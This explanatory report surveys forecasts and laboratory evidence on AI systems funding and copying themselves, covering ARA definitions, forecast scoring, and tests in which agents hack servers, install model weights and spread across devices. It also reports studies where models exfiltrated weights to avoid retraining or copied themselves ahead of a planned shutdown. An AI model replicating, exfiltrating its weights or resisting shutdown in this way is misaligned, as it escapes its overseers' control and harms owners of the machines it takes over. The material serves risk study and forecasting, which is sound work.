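# Forecasting when AI systems could fund and replicate themselves

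## What self-funding and self-replication mean, and what a forecast of them consists of

An AI system funds itself when it earns at least what its own computing and upkeep cost. It replicates itself when it sets up a working copy of itself without a person doing any of the steps. Software that could do both might keep running and multiplying after its makers stopped paying for it or lost track of it. AI developers have planned for this possibility in their written safety policies. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison lists autonomous replication among the policies' capability thresholds, alongside help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Forecasts are of interest because a company cannot prepare for such a threshold in time if it has no idea when its models will cross it.

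Those forecasts differ by years or even decades, and part of the gap arises because people use one name for several different events.

### Agents, weights and copies

The AI models discussed here consist of a file of learned numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, while others publish them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone on the internet can download.

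A model alone only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that carries out tasks of many steps. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that run in a loop. A "scaffolding" program sends the model a goal and a list of available actions, and the model generates text that names its next action. The scaffolding carries out that action, for instance by running a command or loading a web page, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

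*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk tests, lists three things an agent must put on other machines without human supervision to copy itself: the model weights, the application code and the runtime environment. The weights matter most. In the 2023 experiments, the scaffolding called GPT-4 and Claude over the internet, so the models stayed on OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers. Such an agent can copy its scaffolding, but every copy still needs an account that the developer can close. An agent that has the weights on a machine it rents doesn't need that account. It can download the weights of an open-weight model, but somebody has to leak or steal those of a closed model first.

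A definition of self-replication should also specify that the thing copied is an AI, because much simpler software can copy itself too. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a fleet of rented servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server holds a Bitcoin wallet and follows a short list of fixed rules every twelve hours. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its money to the running server with the most money. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it extends the lease. If it can pay for a new server and still keep a safe reserve, it rents one, installs the code there and transfers 40% of its remaining Bitcoin to it. In a simulation that started with €10,000 and had no further income, the fleet grew to 33 servers before the money ran out on day 153. With a simulated income, the fleet stayed at 40 to 80 running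 servers over 510 days, during which 268 servers were created and 190 shut down.

No language model makes any of these decisions. The fleet shows that a script can routinely handle renting, paying and copying once money comes in, but the researchers supplied that income themselves. The fleet is also not fully independent of people, because every server checks a shared code repository once a minute and installs whatever it finds there. Anyone who controls the repository can therefore control the whole fleet.

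### When an agent pays its own way

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write the condition for self-funding as an inequality. Over some chosen period, such as a day or a week,

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools and services, rented computers and storage, payment fees, and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite reported operating costs of about a dollar an hour for some systems in certain configurations, but say other agent frameworks are very expensive to run. Even at one dollar an hour, an agent that runs nonstop has to earn $168 a week to cover its operating costs.

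Whether an agent covers its costs depends on the period measured, since it may make a profit in one lucky week and lose money over the year. The inequality also uses expected values, so an agent whose trades make a small profit on average can satisfy it and still go bankrupt in a bad month, with no sponsor to rescue it. Nor does the inequality include a term for unpaid human help. If the owner opens the bank account, passes the identity check and placates the customers, the agent's accounts make it look more self-sufficient than it is. Qu and colleagues deal with this separately by excluding any system that needs ongoing human participation. As of April 2026, they found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

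### Autonomous replication and adaptation

The usual name for the combination is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It comes from METR, then called ARC Evals, whose 2023 report is the one by Kinniment and colleagues. They count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
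- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy has failed and adopt another.

The phrase "to the extent that" makes ARA a matter of degree. The researchers deliberately left escape from a developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if somebody had already leaked or stolen the weights. The system would not need to escape in that case.

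"Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks" measures progress toward autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) with twelve tasks, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet or installing a small open model on a rented server, chosen because they seemed easier than ARA itself. An agent capable of ARA should manage most of the twelve. The agents tested in 2023 completed only the easiest, which was good evidence that they were far from ARA. However, an agent that passes all twelve may still be unable to survive outside a test.

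Other organisations define ARA differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a stricter definition, under which a model must be able to keep itself running, copy itself, resist shutdown, obtain what it needs to continue and grow, and break the law in ways that add up to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition excludes anything a system achieves with abilities that OpenAI tracks separately, such as cyberattack. An agent that did honest freelance work, rented servers and quietly copied itself could fully meet METR's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's. An earlier Anthropic definition, quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), required only "meaningful progress" towards accumulating resources,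 exploiting security flaws, deceiving humans and surviving without them, rather than success. OpenAI's definition may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework.

Loss of control is a related but broader idea. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting it from public sources, uses the International AI Safety Report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the term "poorly defined to date". An agent can fund and copy itself while its owner can still shut it down, and a system can escape control without earning any money.

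### A ladder of milestones

The table lists, in rough order of difficulty, six milestones between a program that starts a second copy of itself and a machine civilisation.

| Milestone | What has to happen | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| A copy on the same machine | A second working instance starts beside the original | The machine and everything on it |
| A copy on another machine, in a test | The agent puts weights, code and runtime environment on a second computer | The computers, the network and usually the instruction to copy |
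| Rented computing paid for from earnings | Income covers the running costs, and the agent buys the server time itself | Customers, hosting companies, perhaps the starting capital |
| A population that replaces its losses | New copies appear at least as fast as old ones disappear | Customers and hosts, though no single one is indispensable |
| Spread in the wild | Copies run outside any test, and no operator directs them | Hardware, electricity, the internet |
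| Self-sufficient AI | AI systems and robots run the whole industrial chain, from mines to chips | Nothing |

The stages need not occur in the order listed. Researchers can test copying with an agent that has never earned anything, but Qu and colleagues put earning first in their four-level scheme. Their self-funding agent still runs on a single host, which can switch it off however much money it has. An agent on stolen computing power could also spread in the wild without paying for it.

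Qu and colleagues say that for a population to replace its losses, new copies must start faster than hosts and authorities take copies down. Meeting this criterion does not guarantee survival. In a standard birth-and-death calculation, if each copy starts a new one every ten days on average and survives for twenty, the expected population doubles about every two weeks. But a lineage that begins with a single copy still has an even chance of dying out, because the original and its few early descendants may disappear before they reproduce. Passing the threshold makes lasting survival possible, and a large population makes it likely. The simulated video servers had more births than deaths, but that is little evidence about how copies would fare against takedowns, since the design has servers expire when they cannot pay their rent and nobody was trying to take them down.

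The top of the ladder is a milestone that the forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) to replace "artificial general intelligence", a term she finds too vague to forecast. It is a set of AI systems, along with their physical infrastructure, that could keep making more copies indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". To keep running, the systems would have to repair power plants and data centres. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and construct the buildings to house them, mostly using robots. An agent that pays its own server bill is very far from this. It differs from other software mainly in who pays the bill, and it still depends on people at every point, as customers, landlords and electricians.

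Cotra treats self-sufficiency as a late milestone and suggests weaker versions of it. In a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she asks how many humans an AI population would still need, and whether those people would need expertise or could simply follow instructions through an earpiece. She finds it plausible that thousands would be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because so much of the work is geographically scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of tasks that a robot cannot handle, that person has to be in Chile. The two share a definition of full self-sufficiency but differ by decades on when it will arrive, because they disagree about robots.

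### How much the choice of milestone moves the date

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that changing a milestone's definition can easily "double or triple" a median forecast when the forecaster expects the milestone within a few years. Her own forecasts for AI research use three milestones. AI systems reach *adequacy* when they could make some progress without humans, however slowly. They reach *parity* when losing the AIs would hurt progress more than losing the humans, and *supremacy* when removing the humans would speed up progress. She expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within one more. Her answer to when AI will "automate AI research" could therefore be two, four or five years, depending on the definition.

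The effect is largest when the forecast date is near. Three extra years more than double a forecast of two years but add less than a tenth to a forecast of forty. The same applies to self-funding. One forecaster may mean an agent that covers a small server bill for a month, and another may mean an agent that outbids human freelancers year after year. The time between the first agent and the second could easily be longer than the wait for the first.

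### Capability, event and detection

Even after the milestone is defined, a forecast can refer to three different dates. The capability date is when some system could reach the milestone if somebody set it to the task. The event date is when a system actually reaches it, which may be much later, or never. The detection date is when other people find out.

Tests provide evidence about capability. When a model refused a task, Kinniment and colleagues had the human overseer replace the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let the run continue, because they wanted to measure ability, not inclination. They also warned that their results put no upper limit on what a model could do, since better scaffolding or further training might produce a more capable agent from the same weights. A success in a fair test therefore shows that the capability date has passed, while a failure doesn't show whether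 it has.

The gap between when AI systems could fund and replicate themselves and when they do depends on people as well as machines. Somebody may launch such an agent for profit or as an experiment, nobody may bother, or hosting companies may shut it down at once. The definition of self-sufficient AI, unusually, already includes deployment, so an AI able to run power plants does not qualify while humans still run them. Cotra regards this as an advantage because she expects companies to automate their own supply chain as soon as they can, and doubts that obstacles would delay them by more than a couple of years. A reader who thinks regulation, capital or habit would delay them longer should forecast a longer gap between capability and deployment than she does.

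People may not notice either milestone until after it has been reached. Cotra points out in Planned Obsolescence that it will be hard to tell when AI systems first become adequate at research, since nobody would hand the work over to systems that could barely do it. For self-sufficiency, she expects an ambiguous period in which a few humans still do scattered parts of the work and no one can tell how replaceable they are. A self-funding agent in the wild might be even harder to spot, because to a hosting company it would look like any customer who pays on time.

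The probability in a forecast depends on whether it refers to the capability, its use, or confirmed use. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the capability exists by the end of 2028. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that a system uses it in the world by then, and if that happens, a 70% chance that someone credible confirms it by the same deadline. Her probability is then 60% for the capability, 30% for its use, and 21% for confirmed use. These numbers could appear in separate headlines as rival forecasts, although they all come from the same person.

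### Forecasts and their scores

A forecast gives either the probability that something happens by a deadline or a probability distribution over possible dates. The second form contains the first, because adding up the probability before any deadline gives the chance of the event by then. If a forecaster sees a steady 10% chance each year, the chance within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not, is between six and seven years away. If the forecaster gives "never" more than half the probability, there is no median date, and a forecaster who names one anyway is assuming, without saying so, that the event will happen.

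Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a forecasting question as yes or no. Without them, it can be unclear what a forecast claims. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra recalled a panel whose members expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years, and also to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten. When she pressed them on the tension between these forecasts, they backed away from the moderator's definition of general intelligence and said the term was unclear.

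The question "Will an AI agent support itself for 90 days before 2030?" does not specify whether a person may supply the starting money, whether donations from onlookers count as earnings, whether stolen computing counts as a saving, or who inspects the accounts. The question's author can specify each of these, but doing so has drawbacks. For example, requiring a published report from a named organisation makes the question easy to resolve, but forecasters must then predict whether the event will be detected and reported, as well as whether it will happen.

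Two common ways to judge a forecaster once questions have resolved are calibration and the Brier score. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. ForecastWatch gives the example of whether it rains 30% of the time when the forecaster says 30%. But a forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated and never warn anyone of a storm. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones. *Brier score composition* (Van Gelder, 2015) describes it as the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a lower score is better.

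| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

A bold forecast improves the score a little when it is right and worsens it a lot when it is wrong, so a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If the true chance is *p* and she states *x*, her expected score is (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when she states *p*. With a true chance of 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.24, and stating 0.9 gives 0.33.

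A forecaster's score on a single question can depend more on luck than on skill. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.9 scores better than one who gave it 0.6, even if 0.6 was the better reading of the evidence. It takes many resolved questions to tell which forecaster is better.

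## Laboratory tests of self-replication

Laboratory tests bear on the capability date for the two lowest milestones, a copy on the same machine and a copy on another machine. Researchers give an agent some computers, tell it to copy itself and check whether the copy works. Success rates in the published tests range from 0% to 90%. Stronger models generally do better, but much of the variation comes from how much of the task the researchers did beforehand.

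### Copies on one server

BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* describes two early results from Fudan University in Shanghai. Researchers connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to a scaffolding program and ran ten trials. Llama made a working copy of itself in 50% of them and Qwen in 90%. BGR's main caveat was that the models had followed an order, which is unsurprising behavior for an AI.

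Ten trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With five successes in ten, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 24% to 76%, and with nine in ten it runs from 60% to 98%. The ranges overlap, so the experiment can't establish that Qwen was the better replicator. But both ranges are well above zero, and the researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model could replicate itself at all.

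In March 2025 the Fudan team expanded the test to 32 models and ran ten trials on each. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that 11 of the 32 could copy themselves. The team mostly chose open-weight models, whose copies can run without an account with the developer.

Each agent had to log in to a target device, copy its code and weights to it, install and start the model, and start the agent program that takes instructions. The target had only basic software, so the agent had to find out what was missing and install it. A trial counted as a success if the new model and the new agent program both answered requests and did not depend on the original. The larger models had two hours. The target device was a container, an isolated software environment that behaves like a separate computer, and it ran on a physical server in the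 laboratory. The experiment therefore falls between the two lowest milestones.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on parts of the replication task and concluded that the risk was minimal. But the Fudan team got full copies from models that ranked well below OpenAI's and Google's on public leaderboards. The team attributed some of the difference to scaffolding, and complained that the companies had not published enough detail about their own scaffolding for anyone to repeat the tests. The Fudan scaffolding made the model explain its situation, list what it still lacked, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead before each action.

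A simpler explanation for the agents' success is that the task was easy. Most of a successful run is ordinary command-line work, such as finding files, copying them, checking that a network port is free, starting a program and reading the error messages. A system administrator could write a short script to do all of it. The agents had no such script and worked out the procedure themselves, which shows some ability to plan and fix mistakes. But nobody was guarding the target, and the agents had permission to access it.

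The pattern across models is more useful to a forecaster than the headline count. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). Every model that succeeded averaged at least 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. This suggests that models became able to copy themselves as their general ability improved, without developers having to train them for it.

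The team also tested harder conditions, including missing software on the target, a restricted network and too little disk space. Some runs succeeded under each condition, which shows that success was possible but not that it was likely.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, took the opposite approach and divided replication into pieces. In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, published 86 tasks grouped into 20 families. The tasks cover four domains:

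- obtaining resources, such as computing power;
- exfiltrating weights, which means getting a copy of them out of the place where the developer keeps them;
- replicating onto new computers;
- persisting on those computers for a long time.

The five models that Black and colleagues tested could rent servers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and exfiltrate model weights protected only by simple security. The models struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and hosting companies run on new customers, and to set up copies of themselves robust enough to last. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in these areas or had human help.

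The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9. The score is "pass@10", the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 50% when *p* is only 6.7%, or about one success in fifteen attempts. That's reasonable for a task an agent can repeat without drawing attention, like installing software, but too generous for one where the first failure gets the agent's account closed.

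A model that passed every task family might still fail to replicate itself from end to end. An agent that completes each of six steps 70% of the time gets through all six in about 12% of attempts, if the steps are independent. They usually aren't, because a careless setup in the second step can make the fifth impossible. Tests of separate tasks don't capture this, since the agent gets a clean start each time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* accordingly does not claim that success on all the components guarantees end-to-end replication.

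Failing a test of one component doesn't rule out self-replication either. For example, an agent that cannot pass an identity check might find a hosting company that doesn't require one, or a person might pass the check for it.

For the trends report, AISI ran RepliBench on seven models. The models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for instance at navigating a cloud company's website. They did worse at copying themselves onto the machines and keeping access to them. One difficult task, Recursive Replication, requires an agent to place copies across a network of machines and then tests whether a copy can do the same.

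*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites the report for a rise in AISI's measure of replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This is strong evidence of fast progress on the component skills of replication. It is weaker evidence of how much difficulty remains, because the models still struggled with the tasks closest to replication, and a population of agents would need those abilities to replace its losses. AISI's data also end before the release of the strongest models that Air and colleagues tested.

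*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, grades the copies as well as the act of copying. It rates each model on one scale for replication and another for persistence, and also requires replication to work in different computing environments. An agent that can copy itself only onto a machine identical to its own would meet the Fudan definition but would not spread far.

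### Breaking in and installing a copy

A May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and self-replication together. The researchers gave an agent one machine and the address of a second, and told it to break into the second machine and install a working AI model with its scaffolding there. The target ran a website with one planted weakness. A run counted as a success when the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran more than a thousand trials and excluded runs in which the model refused the task.

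| Model | Working copies, refusals left out | Rate | Rate if refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
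| Qwen3.6-35B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 nine months later. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 seven months after GPT-5. Chance cannot plausibly explain either rise. The 95% interval runs from about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and from 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it copied the weights across in only 8 and got a working model in 2. Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but only 6 of those copies answered a request. Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36 runs, and 29 of the copies worked. The rise from 6% to 81% of runs producing a working model therefore measures how quickly the models improved at setting up a large AI model on an unfamiliar machine. It is almost no evidence of how quickly they are improving at breaking into machines, because the targets were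 too easy to show any improvement.

The same figures show the weakness of testing parts separately. GPT-5 logged in to the target in 45 of 47 runs but never produced a working copy.

Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT don't have access to their own weights, so Air and colleagues had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. A copy that Opus 4.6 sets up is therefore a Qwen agent, and it will attack the next machine with Qwen's abilities. A lineage that Opus 4.6 started would have a success rate of 81% in its first generation and something like Qwen's 19% after that.

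Results from different companies' models are also only roughly comparable. The Claude and GPT agents did the whole task in one session with custom scaffolding, while the Qwen agents used other scaffolding and had to hand the copying over to a second agent. Qwen3.5-122B took control of the target in 30 runs but launched the second agent in only 15. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B had less data to move, which may have helped it reach the same 33% as GPT-5.4. Air and colleagues attribute most of the late failures to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of working memory. They did not tune the scaffolding for any of the open-weight models, and doing so could probably raise the rates.

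#### Copies that make copies

Whether a copy can make another copy matters more than a single replication. To test this, the researchers saved the exact state of a machine after a successful run by Qwen3.5-122B and sent the agent on that machine against a new target. It succeeded in 9% of runs against the second target and 6% against the third, again excluding refusals. The copies refused in 327 of 421 runs against the third target, so at least some of the safety training was copied with the weights.

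If every agent had only one attempt, a chain of three successes at these rates would happen about once in a thousand tries. But an agent that nobody stops can try again. A copy needs about five attempts on average to make another at a 19% success rate, and about sixteen at 6%. Whether the population grows then depends on how many suitable targets each copy can find and attack before somebody shuts it down. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. If detection took that long, copies would have enough time, and the supply of targets would probably determine whether the population grows.

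The researchers also ran a chain without saved states, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They set up each machine so that the address in the prompt led to the next target, which meant no copy had to search for one. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It spread to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next machine and starting its successor. Palisade then ended the experiment. One completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate, but if the model's 33% success rate had held at every target, a chain of three would succeed about once in 27 attempts.

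#### How far the targets resembled real ones

Air and colleagues list the ways they made the tests easy. The targets had no firewall for the website, no limits on repeated requests and no software to detect intruders. Anyone who broke into the website could also get login details for the whole machine, which is rare on real servers. Every target had graphics processors (GPUs) big enough to run the model, but few internet-facing servers do. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough, which they did not test.

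Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, told the Guardian that such test environments were like "soft jelly". He valued the research but expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using agents to automate known methods than about an AI spreading on its own.

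Air and colleagues answer that other studies show agents getting better at breaking in, and that their own contribution is to show what happens afterward. That is fair, but it limits what a forecaster can conclude from the 81%, which measures only one stage of spread in the wild, under good conditions. To estimate the probability of spread, a forecaster also needs the chances of finding targets, getting past defenders and surviving discovery, which the study does not provide.

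The study gives what it costs to run a copy on legally rented hardware. Qwen3.6-27B fits on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for one to two dollars an hour. This is close to the dollar an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for some systems. The larger Qwen model needs two newer GPUs, which together rent for five to eight dollars an hour.

Using stolen computing removes the cost of paying for it. In issue 467 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Clark (2026) describes a prototype worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer) from researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. The worm runs open-weight models on the GPUs of infected machines and uses the models to work out how to infect more machines.

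### Copies on cheap household devices

If suitable servers are scarce, a replicator might use more common devices. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published experiments on whether an AI could spread across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes, that have weak security and little computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test of whether cheap consumer devices can run a useful model. The researchers linked 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran Gemma4-26B, a 26-billion-parameter model, across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 1,400 an hour. The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, so this part of the work shows only that the hardware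 can run the model, if barely.

#### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

In another experiment, an agent had to get a model running on hardware it had not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, did this on eight of nine types, which included small developer boards, Apple computers and a Google AI chip. Press accounts differ on which model it installed. Scripps News describes small models getting themselves running, while 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese account of the research, says Qwen installed a different model of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model "got inference running", meaning it got a finished model to run, which fits either account. Both tasks take much the same skill, but only installing Qwen3.5-9B would count as the model copying itself.

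The researchers also let agents inherit experience. When an agent got stuck, a new one took over with its predecessor's notes, error messages and record of failed attempts. The success rate of Qwen3.5-9B rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones, with no change to its weights. This is a form of the "adaptation" in autonomous replication and adaptation. A model that fails more than half the time on its own can become fairly reliable if its copies share notes, so testing isolated agents may underestimate what a population of them can do.

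Letting Qwen3.5-9B query a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, 华尔街见闻 reports, because the smaller model could not formulate useful questions.

#### The eight-device network

To test the full replication cycle, Anthropic built a closed network of eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud and placed an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, transfer the files, get a model running there and have the process start again from that device. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

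Tom's Hardware points out that GLM-5.2 was not copying itself. Its weights take up more than a terabyte, far more than the simulated devices could hold, so it ran on a separate server throughout and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each device. In Palisade's tests of Claude and GPT, a strong model also set up a weaker one, but here the strong model stayed in control after the first generation, so switching off its server would have stopped the spread.

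Accounts also differ on which other models could complete the sequence. Tom's Hardware says that no other open-weight model in the test did so without GLM-5.2 directing it, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, says that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" could. Both can be true if the stronger models were closed. In both accounts, the small models that would fit on household devices could carry out individual steps but not reliably complete the sequence.

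The researchers left the devices open, without passwords, so the agents did not have to defeat any security. Scripps News therefore describes the results as a "best-case scenario for the worm". The same models should succeed less often on protected devices, but the experiment doesn't show how much less. Five trials are also too few to measure reliability precisely, since four full successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

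So the models that fit on the hardware cannot yet run the process. Anthropic expects small models to be able to run it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Replication would still be slow. At the rate the TV boxes achieved, Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150. On Palisade's data-centre GPUs, the whole replication took an hour or less. Each household copy would have to keep running for a day or more before it could replicate, and an internet provider could easily notice several gigabytes arriving at a TV box.

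A huge population of agents would not have much computing power either, so the number of copies is a poor guide to what the population could do. Anthropic considered a network of hijacked devices the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android TV boxes. With 15 boxes per copy, the network could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B, but their combined computing power would match only about 40 H100s, an earlier generation of data-centre GPU.

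### Reproducing without a copy of the weights

In most of these tests, the agent either had access to an open-weight model's files or installed some other model. A closed model whose weights haven't been leaked or stolen might instead train a successor on its own outputs. Air and colleagues mention this method, called distillation, as one a capable system might use.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested this method and others in November. Language models in his experiments reproduced by writing out a "genome" that trains their offspring, by copying their own weights with small random changes, and by teaching a child model from samples of their own text. Small language models could replicate and evolve, improving under selection and adapting to narrow niches. The most advanced models could write programs that replicate like this, but Hintze judges that it is still technically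 and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. If he is right, weight security remains a real barrier for closed models, and forecasts of their replication should include a separate estimate for theft or leaks.

Hintze also found that selection tends to lower the mutation rate. Unlike any living organism, a language model can reduce its own mutation rate to zero, and would then stop evolving. Random change may therefore fail to help a population of AI systems adapt. The inherited notes in Anthropic's experiment worked within a few generations and required no training.

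### Whether agents copy themselves unasked

In the main tests, researchers told the agents to replicate. Other studies, several of them summarised by Air and colleagues, looked for attempts without that instruction. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a group of servers and came under operational pressure. Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When then given the chance in a staged setting, the model exfiltrated its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, against 0.5% in a comparison group. The Fudan team reported cases where an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself before it happened.

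Researchers designed these situations to bring the behaviour out. AISI, by contrast, reports no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the measured ability rose. The studies suggest that present models have no standing drive to replicate but will sometimes do so when a goal seems to require it. This mostly affects the expected gap between the date when AI systems can replicate and the date when one does so outside the lab. If agents seldom copy themselves unasked, the first to replicate outside the lab will probably be one that a person launched for that purpose.

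Companies now have less reason to publish tests of this kind. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category, where it no longer delays releases. Forecasters may have to rely more on outside groups like Palisade, which can test closed models only through the access companies sell.

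### What the researchers supplied

The table lists what the agents in four of these tests did not have to obtain themselves. No test required an agent to pay for a copy with money it had earned. RepliBench comes closest because it includes tasks on obtaining resources, but it scores them separately from copying.

| Test | Instructions | Access | Hardware | Money | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
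| Fudan, 32 models | An order to copy itself, with no procedure | A login to a target it was allowed to use | Containers on a laboratory server | Not needed | None |
| RepliBench, by Black and colleagues | One separate task at a time | Varied by task, with simple security around the weights in some | Varied by task, and some tasks required renting servers | Resource tasks, with no link to copying | Identity checks and security measures, which defeated some attempts |
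| Palisade, by Air and colleagues | An order to break in and install a copy | The target's address, a planted weakness and login details within reach | GPU machines at both ends | Not needed | None |
| Anthropic, eight devices | The task of spreading from device to device | Devices without passwords | Eight simulated devices, and a separate server for GLM-5.2 | Not needed | None |

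## Trials of AI agents earning money, and incidents outside the laboratory

Researchers have tested self-funding much less than copying. In the few trials so far, agents run a small shop, compete in a simulated market or do freelance jobs, while people handle whatever requires a legal identity, a bank account or physical work. Some evidence also comes from unplanned incidents in 2025 and 2026, when several laboratory agents did things nobody had authorised. Ordinary malware also shows how far software can spread across other people's devices and how quickly defenders can remove it.

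### A shop run by Claude

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

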